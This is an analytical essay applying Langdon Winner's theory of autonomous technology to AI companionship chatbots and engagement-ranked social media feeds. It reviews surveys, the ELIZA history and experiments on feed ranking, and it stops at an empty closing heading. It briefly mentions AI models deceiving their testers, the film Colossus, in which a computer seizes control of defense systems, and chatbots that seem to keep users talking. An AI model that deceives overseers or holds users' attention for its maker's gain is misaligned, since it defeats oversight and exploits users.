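# Technological drift, reverse adaptation and the technological imperative: Langdon Winner's account of technology out of control, tested on AI

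## What Langdon Winner meant by autonomous technology

Autonomous technology is technology that, in important respects, develops and operates without effective human direction. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner asked why so many writers since the early nineteenth century have believed technology to be out of control, and how much truth the belief contains. His answer concerns large technical systems such as power grids, which are networks of machines, people, organizations and rules that work only when someone coordinates their parts. Winner argued that such systems can escape human control in several ordinary ways, even if the machines have no mind or will. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a good test of the argument because the companies that build it, the data centers that run it and the organizations that adopt it already form such systems.

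### The book and its setting

Winner, born in 1944, earned all three of his degrees in political science at the University of California, Berkeley, according to Monoskop's *Langdon Winner*, a reference page on his work. He later held a chair at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (RPI) in Troy, New York. RPI's *Langdon Winner Awarded 2020 John Desmond Bernal Prize* quotes him as saying that the prize, a career award in the social study of science and technology, acknowledged his lifelong goal of bringing democratic perspectives to the design and use of technologies. That goal matters because readers have often taken him for an enemy of technology as such.

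The book grew out of Berkeley in the 1960s. The university's leaders had defined it as a vast mechanism for research, training and social service, and Winner came to see it as an example of what he calls technological politics, a way of ordering human affairs around technical requirements. In December 1964 a speaker on the steps of Sproul Hall urged students to put their bodies upon the gears and levers of the machine and make it stop. Winner dates his interest in the subject from that speech. He also found a contradiction in it, because a person may have to oppose an institution they still feel considerable affection for.

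Winner used the Vietnam War as an example of a large organization losing track of its own purpose. An evaluation in the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's leaked history of the war, found that as of July 1966 the American bombing of North Vietnam had had no measurable direct effect on Hanoi's ability to support the fighting in the South. Intelligence staff had counted the bridges and railroad tracks that the bombs destroyed, but had not connected those counts to the aim of the campaign. The evaluators then recommended more technology, an electronic barrier across the demilitarized zone. Winner also took the energy crisis that followed the 1973 Middle East war, still recent when he wrote, as a warning about how much can depend on one link in a network. He noted, with some sarcasm, that power companies were announcing a shortage while spending millions to advertise appliances that used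 more power.

Winner's main source is the French social theorist Jacques Ellul, whose book *The Technological Society* he calls his starting point. Ellul used "technique" to mean all the rational methods, in every field of human activity, that aim at the greatest efficiency. The term covers planning and propaganda as well as machinery, and Ellul held that technique had become autonomous and now obeyed its own laws. Winner borrows Ellul's question and much of his vocabulary, but complains that Ellul stretches the concept to cover everything from skyscrapers to roller skating. He also objects that Ellul explains away apparent counterexamples, such as public opinion, as further products of technique, which means no evidence could refute the argument.

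### The tool-use model

"Autonomy" is a political and moral word. In Immanuel Kant's philosophy, a will is autonomous when it follows laws it gives itself, not laws imposed from outside. For a tool, the outside law is human will, so calling technology autonomous means that human will does not govern it. This conflicts with three beliefs that Winner finds at the root of ordinary thinking: that people know best the things they have made, that they firmly control those things, and that the things are neutral, so any good or harm depends on how people use them.

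Together these beliefs support a tool-use model of technology. In this model, a person begins with an end in mind, chooses an instrument after weighing the alternatives, uses it in the established way, and judges the result by the original end. Hanging a picture with a hammer and nail fits the model. Winner says that the model describes one possible relation between ends and means, the one our culture holds up as ideal, but that in practice it is "the exception rather than the rule".

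His reason is that large systems divide up the work. Hardly anyone takes part in a technical process from its conception to its result. Most people enter at only one point, usually the last, as consumers. Someone who switches on a lamp did not help set the electricity network's goals or choose among alternative designs, and does not help run it. Winner calls this "utilization" to distinguish it from use in the full sense. Yet this person also helps keep the network going. Winner remarks that he votes for his electricity company's entire system of interconnections every time he turns on his typewriter.

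The argument shows that no single person carries out the whole sequence, but engineers, regulators and customers might still steer it together. Winner answers that they would have to do so through institutions, chiefly markets and politics, which often fall under the influence of the systems they ought to direct. This part of his case needs the most evidence. He supports it with examples, but "the exception rather than the rule" is his judgment of them, and he offers no count.

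### What Winner denies

Winner compares technology out of control to a crisis in steering a car. Someone is still driving, but the relation between driver and car has become problematic, and is sometimes not what the tool-use model would lead the driver to expect. He denies several times that technology has some mysterious power. When he introduces the technological imperative, he says that it has nothing to do with any occult force. He also says that no one in the tradition he draws on has claimed that technology has separated entirely from human wants. Even Ellul, at one extreme of that tradition, has people desiring, thinking, deciding and acting at each step.

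Winner does not always write this carefully. He writes that large systems "seek" missions and "discover" crises, which can make them sound like creatures. But he explains that such behavior belongs to the aggregate, including the people in it. Each of these sentences therefore explains something only if it can be translated into an account of what managers, engineers, officials and customers do.

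A more serious objection is that the idea hides the people who hold power. Winner quotes Seymour Melman, a critic of the American military economy, who wrote that "Men may be captives, but only of other men." Karl Marx had made a similar point about the factory, where a machine seems to dominate the worker but a capitalist owns the machine. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, even offered runaway technology as a partial excuse for the crimes of the Nazi regime. Winner thinks the excuse fails. He also admits that his approach is one-sided and leaves out much that matters in political life.

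Winner replies to Melman that in many important decisions it makes little difference who is in charge. Once a society relies on a certain system, any intelligent person in authority, given accurate information, would have to meet much the same requirements. The disagreement is therefore about a factual question, whether different people with different interests would decide differently if they took over. Melman is right in cases where they would, and talk of autonomous technology only obscures those cases. In other cases, Winner has found something that the study of elites misses. The answer may differ between technologies, and between decisions about the same technology.

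### A process and a disposition

Winner ends his second chapter with a formula for all the kinds of uncontrolled change he has discussed so far. Each combines an actual process in the world with people's disposition to let it continue with little intervention. Together, the process and the disposition produce what he calls technological dynamism, a historical movement that continues largely without conscious human guidance.

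City noise shows both the process and the disposition. Cities grew louder over the years, and people mostly let it happen, although Winner points out that the change was simple and slow enough for them to have anticipated it and set limits before it endangered health. He traces this passivity to several sources. One is the belief that tools are neutral, which makes their design look like a matter for experts. Another is faith in progress, which long made it something of a virtue to put up with pollution and congestion. He gives most weight to a third, which is that technology allows people to forget, as a water supply is meant to free them from thinking about water.

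The formula makes Winner's position weaker than technological determinism, the view that technology develops by an inner logic and then shapes society accordingly. In his 1980 essay *Do Artifacts have Politics?*, Winner says that studying social circumstances provides an antidote to the naive form of that view. In the 1977 book he calls the modern condition "somnambulism", or sleepwalking, from which a person can wake, and he expressly contrasts it with determinism. He also grants that people choose and direct many technological changes, and he invites readers to send him a list, promising to reply with a list in agreement.

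A claim of autonomy can therefore fail in two ways. The process may not exist, or people may be intervening in it. The second is hard to judge because people who leave a change alone may never have considered it, or may have considered it and approved. Only those who never considered it are sleepwalking, but the two cases look much alike from outside.

### Three mechanisms of unequal rank

Three of the mechanisms that Winner describes are of most use for thinking about AI.

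- **Technological drift** is change that accumulates from the effects of many technologies and that no one chose or controlled as a whole. Families bought televisions one at a time to be entertained, and only after almost thirty years did social scientists take up the question of what television does to children.
- **Reverse adaptation** is the adjustment of human ends to match the means available. A person who takes up speed reading may come to judge reading by words per minute and forget that slow reading leaves room for thought.
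- **The technological imperative** is the requirement that, once people have chosen a technology, they rebuild its surroundings to supply what it needs. A car is of little use without roads, fuel and repair shops.

The three ideas do not carry equal weight in the book. Drift and the imperative first appear in the second chapter, "Engines of Change", which surveys ideas about why technology changes and why the changes elude control. Winner says there that change is by no means the most interesting of his topics. He writes in the introduction that if invention stopped altogether, many problems about the meaning of technology in human life would remain.

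The political theory Winner builds in the fifth and sixth chapters gives little weight to remote side effects. He thinks most complaints about them serve to justify another layer of technique. His criticism is that technologies are badly made, rather than the usual one that people misuse them. Reverse adaptation is central to the theory, and Winner calls it the key to how large systems acquire their ends. Together with the technological imperative, it defines technocracy as he understands it, a state of affairs in which public decisions cope with the needs of existing technical systems, no matter who makes the decisions. Drift has a smaller role in these chapters but returns in the seventh, where he argues that each new technical solution adds to a complexity that cannot be solved.

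This ranking affects what would count as evidence about AI. Even a long list of harms that nobody foresaw would support only the idea of drift, not the theory's central claim. Supporting that claim would require finding organizations or publics that changed what they wanted to suit what the systems could do.

### Unsteered systems and machines with their own goals

Much of the present worry about AI is that a model might acquire goals its developers did not intend and pursue them against human wishes. This theme appeared in fiction long before it reached the laboratories. Winner discusses the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, in which a giant computer takes control of the American and Soviet defense systems and has its inventor locked up. He reads such living machines as symbols. The strange life in them is human life, which people have put into their devices as work and thought and then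 stopped directing. He says vulgar science fiction films make the mistake of imagining that this life arises spontaneously in the machine.

Winner comes closer to the modern worry in a passage on computer programs. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had argued that a programmer might set up an evolving program without understanding its limitations, and so would not deserve full credit or full responsibility for what it did. Winner asks what would stop such a program from developing "a lethal edge". But his chapter is about responsibility, and he is troubled that nobody would answer for the damage. He does not discuss whether the program might have aims of its own.

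The two kinds of autonomy can occur separately. Drivers control ordinary cars, but cars are still an autonomous technology in Winner's sense, because a city that has grown up around them cannot easily decide to do without them. Driverless taxis steer themselves, but they are not autonomous in his sense if a city council can license ten, watch the results for a year and cancel the trial.

The same holds for AI. A company could build a model that does exactly what its users ask, while the firms, offices and power networks around it grew in a direction that nobody had chosen. A model with goals of its own might also appear in a society well able to shut it down. Evidence that models deceive their testers or obey their users therefore neither supports nor refutes Winner's claim. The two problems might make each other worse, since people who cannot slow the spread of a technology will probably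 find it hard to withhold an unsafe version of it, but that would need separate evidence. Applied to AI, Winner's claim is about whether the developers, customers, investors and governments who make up the system can still decide what it is for and change its course.

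## Technological drift: how unplanned effects accumulate

Winner proposes "technological drift", the combined, unchosen effects of many technologies, as a better name for what others called determinism. The economist Robert Heilbroner had written that technological determinism belongs to a particular period of history, when technical change outpaces the agencies that might guide it. To Winner, this looks more like many currents of innovation moving toward uncertain destinations than like a process governed by a law.

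The argument has four steps. Engineers and companies develop each technology for a narrow purpose and consider only a few of its effects. The technologies then act on one another, and on the people around them, in ways that no person or institution anticipated. Nobody oversees the whole, and there are almost no means of regulating it except in cases of extreme danger. The people who lose from the change usually find out too late to prevent it.

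Winner's example for the middle steps is a badly built supertanker that breaks up and spreads oil on the beaches. Many people made choices that led to the wreck, such as the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis, who decided to build a fleet, and the designers who settled the shape of the ships. But the wreck also depends on decades of technical and social change, and Winner finds it odd to say that "we" chose all that, because "we do not remember having been consulted."

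The last step is about politics. In the American theory of pluralism, which Winner traces from James Madison to the political scientists David Truman and Robert Dahl, interest groups protect people's welfare. People see that something threatens them, organize, and fight for their share. This works only if they see the threat in time. A group that forms after the effects are established can ask for little more than compensation or a larger share of the benefits. Winner calls this "barndoor closure", since the horses have already gone. This step matters because a society that noticed its mistakes quickly and could easily reverse them would not be adrift, even though it would still have side effects.

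### The snowmobile in northern Finland

Winner's most detailed example comes from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto, who studied the Skolt Sámi, a reindeer-herding people of northern Finland whom Winner calls Lapps, an older name. Pelto did fieldwork among them in 1958–59, before the snowmobile arrived, and again in 1967, so he could compare the two periods.

A schoolteacher brought the first snowmobile to the region and used it mainly for fishing trips. Herders soon saw that it would speed up their work. In Winner's summary of Pelto, the Skolts could now do the annual roundup in a single operation, so they gave up the winter herding that had kept people and animals in close contact. Tame reindeer went wild. The herds shrank, possibly because the chases strained pregnant females. Many families could not afford to buy and run the machines, so they sold their stock and left herding, and some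 herders became wage laborers. Those who did well bought washing machines, telephones and chain saws, which people came to regard as needs. A highly egalitarian society very quickly became hierarchical.

*Technological change and its impact in Arctic regions* (Müller-Wille and Pelto, 1971) gives a clearer, detailed account of how this happened in the neighboring parish of Utsjoki. Four wealthy and influential herders bought snowmobiles there in late 1962. A machine cost about $1,000 to $1,400 in 1969, which only richer herders could afford. But snowmobiles gave their owners such an advantage that everyone else had to take on a severe financial burden to buy one, or drop out. Within four years the herders had abandoned the reindeer sled (Winner says dogsleds, but in Utsjoki reindeer pulled them). The last person to travel by sled, a 70-year-old, bought a snowmobile too.

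Other technologies contributed. A new road had linked Utsjoki with southern Lapland in 1957, and refrigerator trucks and mobile slaughterhouses later opened distant markets for reindeer meat. Its price rose, and the gains went mostly to the small group who could afford snowmobiles. This makes the case a better example of drift than Winner's account suggests, since his definition requires several technologies to interact. But the decline of the herds is weak evidence against the snowmobile. Winner says only "possibly", and Müller-Wille and Pelto mention that several hundred reindeer starved in one Utsjoki district in the spring of 1968, after extreme weather.

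The herders made their own choices about how to use snowmobiles. Those in Utsjoki stopped using dogs for the last stage of the roundup, then brought them back. In the forests farther south, Skolt herders combined snowmobiles with people on skis. Helander-Renvall, in *Logical Adaptation to Modern Technology*, a later study of the same events, stresses how much the herders' knowledge of snow, terrain and animals shaped their use of the machine, and criticizes determinism for treating people as passive. Yet Helander-Renvall also reports enormous social pressure to buy, and says that the wealthier herders had the means to force others to follow. Both accounts can be true, because a herder had considerable freedom in how to use a snowmobile, less in whether to own one, and almost no control over what several hundred of them would do to the community.

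The snowmobile did not have the same effect everywhere. Nakada (2021), who studied four cases of reindeer herding in Russia's Sakha Republic, warns that introducing snowmobiles has not necessarily led to the Finnish pattern. Stammler, in *Mobile Phone Revolution in the Tundra?*, likewise argues that the snowmobile was less revolutionary on the Russian tundra. This variation counts against determinism but not against drift, because drift allows the result to depend on prices, landscape, ownership and the other technologies available.

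Finland's herding districts might at least have discussed how many snowmobiles to allow, or whether to share them. Each district already set a limit on the number of reindeer, and one bought two of the first snowmobiles for its members to try out. Müller-Wille and Pelto describe no attempt by the districts to steer the change.

### Effects that people could have foreseen

Winner divides unintended consequences into two classes. Some are absolutely unforeseen and uncontrollable. Others "are susceptible to foresight and control but are never limited by either one". He puts many familiar troubles in the second class, including pollution, congested cities and urban noise. Leaded gasoline also belongs there, since public health experts were warning about it in the 1920s. The snowmobile had effects of both kinds. Helander-Renvall says the danger of accidents was difficult to calculate in the 1960s,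 whereas anyone who knew the price of the machine and the income of a poor herder could have guessed who would drop out.

The division matters because of an old objection to the idea of drift, that every action has effects nobody can foresee. Winner does not dispute this and supplies most of the evidence for it. The Athenian statesman Solon wrote that there is danger in all action and no telling how a thing will end once begun. Marcus Aurelius observed that nearly all things are connected with one another. The philosopher Hannah Arendt argued that an act sets off a chain of reactions whose meaning is clear only when the chain is complete. If drift meant only this, it would not be specific to technology, and people could do nothing about it.

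Winner replies that the second class is avoidable, because it comes from neglect and not from the nature of action. This seems right, but almost any effect looks foreseeable once it has happened, so he needs evidence from before the event that people could have foreseen it, such as a warning from someone who knew the subject. He also needs to explain why neglect should be worse with technology than with, say, new laws or wars, which have foreseeable bad effects too.

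Winner remarks that unintended consequences are "not not intended", meaning that the original plan seldom contains anything aimed at preventing them. A car company does not intend to cause traffic jams, but its plans do not include preventing them. Winner also argues that people know technology always does more than they planned, and that they count on it. They expect some good surprises from any invention and accept the bad ones as necessary evils. On this view, technology is most productive when nobody foresees or controls the full range of its results. Insisting on knowing in advance what the computer would mean for civilized life would have gone against the way modern societies normally proceed.

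Winner calls this "voluntary determinism". Change looks determined because people do not steer it, but they have agreed not to, and the arrangement serves them "as long as we avoid demanding to know the outcomes too early". The agreement is mostly tacit, and Winner infers it from habits of speech and the lack of precautions, so it is hard to check. One could also describe the arrangement more favorably, as a society's policy of letting people try things and dealing with the harms as they appear, because it expects to gain more than it loses. That policy would be defensible, provided that the society looks for the harms and can still act when it finds them.

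The word "unintended" can also serve as an excuse. The essay *Unintended by Design* argues that the phrase "unintended consequences" helps technology designers dismiss ethical and political concerns. Under Winner's double negative, designers who took no precautions cannot excuse themselves by saying they meant no harm.

### Merton's analysis and Collingridge's dilemma

Two better-known ideas resemble drift. In a 1936 article on the unanticipated consequences of purposive social action, the sociologist Robert Merton asked why people fail to foresee the results of their actions. He listed ignorance, error, basic values that forbid a person to consider the consequences, and public predictions that change the behavior they predict. He also listed the "imperious immediacy of interest", which means wanting the immediate result so much that one does not consider the others. This last cause is close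 to Winner's second class.

But Merton starts with an action and asks what the actor failed to foresee. Drift is the sum of many actions, and it could occur even if each actor sensibly forecast the effects of their own small part. "Unanticipated" is also narrower than "unintended". A herder who buys a snowmobile knowing that snowmobiles will price out the neighbors has anticipated the effect without intending it. Such cases fit Winner's second class but not Merton's title. Merton adds that unforeseen effects need not be bad. Winner agrees, but notes that the debate of his time was almost entirely about the bad ones, because everyone assumed that the good ones needed no attention.

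David Collingridge described the dilemma of control in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), three years after Winner's book. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it has become so entrenched that change is slow and expensive. Winner's point about interest groups that form too late resembles the second half of this dilemma.

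They differ over the first half. Collingridge's would-be controller wants to act early but lacks the knowledge, whereas in Winner's second class the knowledge was available, or easy to get, and nobody used it. Collingridge distrusted forecasts and advised people to choose technologies that they could easily correct later. That advice is sensible if ignorance is the problem, but it won't do much for a society that has been told about a harm and carries on. We can tell the two situations apart by looking at what people knew at the start, and for chatbots there is a good record of that.

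### Chatbots as companions

In 2026 the polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Australians rated these relationships most highly. Almost half of those who had one called it "high quality", compared with 12% in Poland.

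Most emotional and social use of AI seems to have been unplanned. The clearest evidence concerns American adults. According to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026), 27% of those who use the internet have significant emotional or social dealings with AI. Shimabukuro (2026), reviewing the same survey, notes that 83% of this group had used ChatGPT in the previous six months, while only 8% had used Character.AI, an app built for companionship. He concludes that people have mostly drifted into confiding in general-purpose assistants. They may have first used them for help with an essay or a recipe.

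When a company sells companionship, attachment is the product, so it is not drift. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) notes that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has floated AI companions as a solution to American loneliness. General assistants fall somewhere between planned and unplanned effects, because their makers may gain from long conversations. In the Elon survey, 27% of companion users said their chatbot at times seems to want to keep them talking. It is also hard to separate planned from unplanned effects on social media, where companies rank posts to hold attention on a larger scale.

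There was reason to foresee the attachment, because Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had seen it in the 1960s. His 1966 paper *ELIZA* describes a program that picked out key words in a typed sentence and applied simple rules to produce a reply. He had built it to study conversation between people and machines, not to keep anyone company. One version, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on it for months and knew it was a program, yet after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. The Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) reproduces his account, in which he says he was startled at how quickly and deeply people became involved. He later wrote that very short exposure to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people", as quoted in Smithsonian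 magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*.

These are anecdotes from one laboratory, and Weizenbaum measured nothing. Still, they are the sort of evidence that the charge of neglect requires, because the person who knew the program best published them decades before modern chatbots. If a crude program could draw people in within minutes, a fluent one was likely to do so too. Attachment to chatbots therefore belongs in Winner's second class. But nobody could have predicted from ELIZA how many people would become attached, or how it would affect them over the years.

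The harm is still uncertain. Gallup found that young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but its researchers say they cannot tell whether lonely people turn to AI or AI affects their social lives. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for twelve months, and The Star reports that talking to a chatbot did not make them less lonely. Antipov (2026), in the Russian news report *Алгоритм выслушает, но не спасёт*, cites University of British Columbia research in which conversations with other students reduced loneliness by about 9% and conversations with a chatbot by 2%. These figures suggest that chatbots are a poor remedy for loneliness, but not that they cause it.

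Other things matter more to young people's wellbeing. *New youth study points beyond phones in New York's mental health debate* (2026) reports that those with comfortable household finances, a safe home and a good relationship with a caregiver rated their lives 3.4 points higher on a 10-point scale than those in the opposite circumstances. Across the countries, a median of 93% had a close friend they saw in person. All these figures are limited because Gallup used online panels not drawn at random in 14 of the 16 countries.

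The last step of Winner's argument, that the losers organize too late, is not yet established here either. Institutions did start late. When France's privacy regulator and an insurer commissioned a survey of people aged 11 to 25 in four European countries in early 2026, nearly half had already discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot, according to Insurance Journal's *Young Europeans Turn to AI Chatbots for Emotional Support, Survey Shows* (2026). But this doesn't show that they started too late. Elon University found that 24% of adult companion users would miss these conversations a lot if they had to stop, and 36% would not miss them at all. The habit looks fairly easy for most of these users to give up.

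One figure from that survey does look like voluntary determinism. Shimabukuro reports that 74% of these users expect AI to bring more social isolation and loneliness. They may be wrong, and each of them may reasonably think that their own conversations do no harm. But they predict a bad result for society and go on contributing to it, much as the later buyers of snowmobiles did.

### Technology assessment as a cure

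The standard remedy when Winner wrote was technology assessment, the study of a technology's likely effects before they set in. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 and closed it in 1995. Winner describes technology assessment as a two-part program. Researchers would study the impacts of new technologies and warn citizens and officials early. Governments would then alert people to interests they did not know they had, so that groups could form in time. Harvey Brooks, Herbert Simon and others observed in a report that people presume technological trends are harmless because no institution has the job of making the strongest possible case against them.

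Winner was "not persuaded", because he thought more data could not repair a confusion about what choice and control mean in such matters. He mocked the plan as a patch on liberal politics, with "an alarm clock under the pillow". He also noticed how anxious the assessors were to reassure everyone. A National Academy of Sciences report insisted that the benefits of technology vastly outweighed the injuries, and that its purpose was not to curb or restrain technology. Assessors who promise this in advance can only describe what is coming. Winner compared such reassurances to a ritual oath that critics must swear before they may go on.

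Winner's criticism of assessment is in tension with his reply to the old objection. If many bad effects are foreseeable, somebody has to foresee them, and it is sensible to call that work assessment. His criticism is better read as a claim that knowledge without authority changes little. The case of ELIZA supports that claim. Weizenbaum's warning had been in print for decades when companies released fluent chatbots to the public, and nothing obliged them to act on it.

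Medicines are a counterexample. In most rich countries, a drug company must test a new drug on people and show the results to a regulator, which looks for foreseeable side effects and can refuse to let the company sell the drug. Some side effects still get through, particularly rare or slow ones. Winner may be right that such demands violate a taboo when people apply them to technology in general, but the taboo evidently doesn't extend to medicine. A regulator could in principle require a similar trial of a chatbot sold to teenagers as a friend.

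## Recommender systems built for engagement: is this drift?

A recommender system is software that chooses which posts, videos or products to show each person, and in what order. Most large social media platforms rank content by the predicted chance that a user will click, watch, comment or share, a practice called engagement optimization. Critics blame it for anger, political hostility and compulsive use. Whether those effects count as drift depends on whether anyone sought them, foresaw them or could have stopped them. The evidence on these questions is unusually good because researchers have run experiments on real feeds, journalists have published internal company documents, and executives have testified before juries.

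### How a company ranks a feed

When a user opens the app, the software gathers a set of candidate posts. For each post, a model trained on past behavior estimates the probability of each possible reaction. The software multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has set, and adds the results:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a comment × chance of a comment) + …

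The posts with the highest scores go to the top. Real systems make many further adjustments, but this is the core of the method.

Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 15 (these numbers are invented). Post A, a photograph of a friend's dog, has a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment, so it scores 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35. Post B, a complaint about a politician, has a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a comment. It scores 0.05 + 0.60 = 0.65 and appears first, although the user is four times as likely to like Post A. If a comment had a weight of 5, the two posts would tie at 0.25, and with any lower weight Post A would appear first.

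The model estimates the probabilities, but people choose the weights, and facts about users can't determine whether a comment should count as much as 5 likes or 15. The formula also treats kind and furious comments alike unless the company adds a separate prediction to distinguish them. Angry posts can therefore rise without anyone at the company wanting them to, as long as they draw comments and comments are weighted heavily.

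Real platforms predict more than two reactions. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that Twitter's ranking in April 2023 used ten, including whether a user would reply to a tweet or spend at least two minutes on it.

### Facebook's 2018 change

In 2012 YouTube began to rank videos by how long people would watch them rather than how many would click, because ranking by clicks had rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails.

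Facebook, too, gave a good reason for changing its ranking in January 2018. Mark Zuckerberg announced that the feed would favor "meaningful social interactions", chiefly conversations among friends and family, over passively watched videos. He said he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. Internal documents that The Wall Street Journal published in September 2021 show that Facebook had a second motive, since staff were worried about a decline in comments and original posts.

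The documents also show when people inside the company learned of side effects. In autumn 2018 the head of the publisher BuzzFeed wrote to a Facebook official that the new ranking was rewarding divisive material. By April 2019 staff were reporting that European political parties complained they had shifted to more negative posts because those now did better. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative. Facebook's data scientists proposed a fix, and in spring 2020 the company applied it to posts about politics and health. According to an April 2020 staff memo, Zuckerberg did not want to extend it to other subjects if that would materially reduce the interactions the company was counting.

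The Washington Post reported in October 2021 that from 2017 Facebook had counted each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. In 2019 Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts drawing angry faces were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or toxic content. The company cut the weight of the angry face in stages and set it to zero in September 2020.

The leaked documents are only a selection, and staff who write memos about a problem usually want something done about it. The parties' complaints were not measurements, and politicians have an interest in blaming Facebook for their own negative posts. A Facebook executive told the Journal that people will exploit any system like this in some way, and that the company had a team to deal with it. Even so, the documents show that the company had heard about the problem within about a year of the change.

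### What the experiments measured

Milli and colleagues directly tested whether ranking promotes hostile posts. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten latest tweets from accounts the same user followed. Each user then rated both sets of tweets, mixed in random order. The ranked tweets expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger and 0.24 more hostility toward the other political side. (A standard deviation measures how widely ratings vary, and researchers usually call a difference of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.) Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. Users also felt worse about the other side after reading the ranked tweets, by 0.17 standard deviations.

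These are reactions to single tweets and may soon fade. The larger experiments test for lasting effects, and most measure affective polarization, the gap between how people feel about supporters of their own party and supporters of the opposing one. Researchers often ask people to rate these feelings on a "thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment run with Meta during the 2020 American election. The researchers moved some consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a feed that showed the newest posts first and left others on the usual ranking. *Social media use falls if algorithm-based feeds removed, study finds* (2023), a news report, gives the number of volunteers as around 40,000. People on the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw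 less uncivil content on Facebook, but on both platforms they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, so the usual ranking had been limiting some bad material. Over three months, the change of feed did not significantly affect their affective polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

The experiment was large enough to detect a change of about 0.03 standard deviations. Affective polarization in the United States has risen by about 1.1 standard deviations in forty years. The result therefore rules out a large effect on one person over a few months, but small effects could still add up over many years.

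Two later teams changed which posts people saw and kept the rest of the ranking. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) in the summer of 2024. A browser extension sent each person's feed to a language model, which identified posts expressing hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules. For seven days, the extension moved these posts down for some users and added them for others, while control groups kept their normal feeds. Users who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party, and users who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. *Science* published the work in 2025.

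*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) was a larger and longer trial of this kind. It tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X at once, for six months around the 2024 election, with 9,386 people. One ranking raised posts that showed curiosity or compassion and lowered insults and outrage. Another added news from a politically varied list of sources. Together the five reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, including a fall of 1.5 degrees in the gap between people's warmth toward the two parties. That gap has grown by about the same amount every two and a half years. The trial changed feeds only on desktop computers, whereas most people use social media on their phones. The final survey drew only 3,739 responses, though the people who dropped out did not differ measurably from those who stayed.

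The experiments found small effects on individual users, but their results point to different causes. Switching to a chronological feed did not change polarization, while moving hostile posts lower in the feed had some effect. These results are compatible, since a chronological feed still contains the hostile posts of everyone a person follows. Two other findings are harder to reconcile. Milli and colleagues found that ranking favors anger, even among political tweets. In an exploratory analysis, Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts draw more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts draw no more than moderate ones. If the exploratory result holds, ranking may favor political posts in general and promote hostile ones only because they are political.

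The sharpest disagreement is about political opinions. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 paid American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Neither feed affected polarization. But people who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more conservative on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations. People who moved the other way did not become less conservative. Gauthier and colleagues explain this by the accounts people follow. The ranked feed led its new users to follow conservative activists, and people who leave it keep following the accounts they found there. This could also explain why Guess and colleagues, who only switched the ranking off, found no effect.

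The explanation is plausible but not proven. Only 24% of the participants had been using the chronological feed, which requires an active choice, and people who make that choice may react differently to a ranked feed. If the explanation is right, it matters for Winner's argument, because a society is adrift only if it cannot easily reverse its mistakes. Users can easily turn the ranked feed off, but its effect continues after they do.

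### Does ranking give users what they want?

The platforms reply that ranking reflects what users want. On this view, clicks and viewing time are better evidence of that than complaints are, because people often say they want serious news and then watch something else. Economists distinguish between revealed preferences, which are inferred from what people do, and stated preferences, which are what people say they want.

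Some of the evidence supports the platforms. Twitter's internal tests found that people spend more time on a ranked feed, and Guess and colleagues found the same on Facebook and Instagram. Later studies, which Milli and colleagues review, found that viewers often reach extremist YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, whereas critics had said that YouTube's recommendations led people there step by step. Users in the Twitter audit said they wanted the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations.

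For political tweets the result was the opposite. Users wanted those chosen by the ranking less than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations. So the platforms' reply fails for the posts that critics worry about most. The platforms might answer that people claim nobler tastes than they have, and this may be partly true. But these users rated actual tweets one at a time, which leaves less room for self-flattery than a general question about what they would like to see.

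Milli and colleagues also built a feed out of the tweets that each user said they wanted. It had less anger and more happiness, but it wasn't a feed of calm debate. It contained fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Giving people what they ask for would remove some hostility and keep the part they enjoy. (The feed drew on only about twenty tweets per user, so a platform with millions to choose from might do better.)

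The results from Stray and colleagues partly support each side. Users given their alternative rankings reported slightly worse experiences than the control group, by 0.038 standard deviations, so a less hostile feed is not necessarily more pleasant. The difference came mainly from the two rankings that added news or posts challenging political stereotypes. But time on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day, while it fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit. At least on X, the existing ranking was showing people divisive posts that did not increase the time they spent there.

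The platforms' reply also has a limit that no survey of users can remove. If a person enjoys a post that makes them despise their neighbors, some of the harm falls on the neighbors, who were not consulted.

### Addictive design in court

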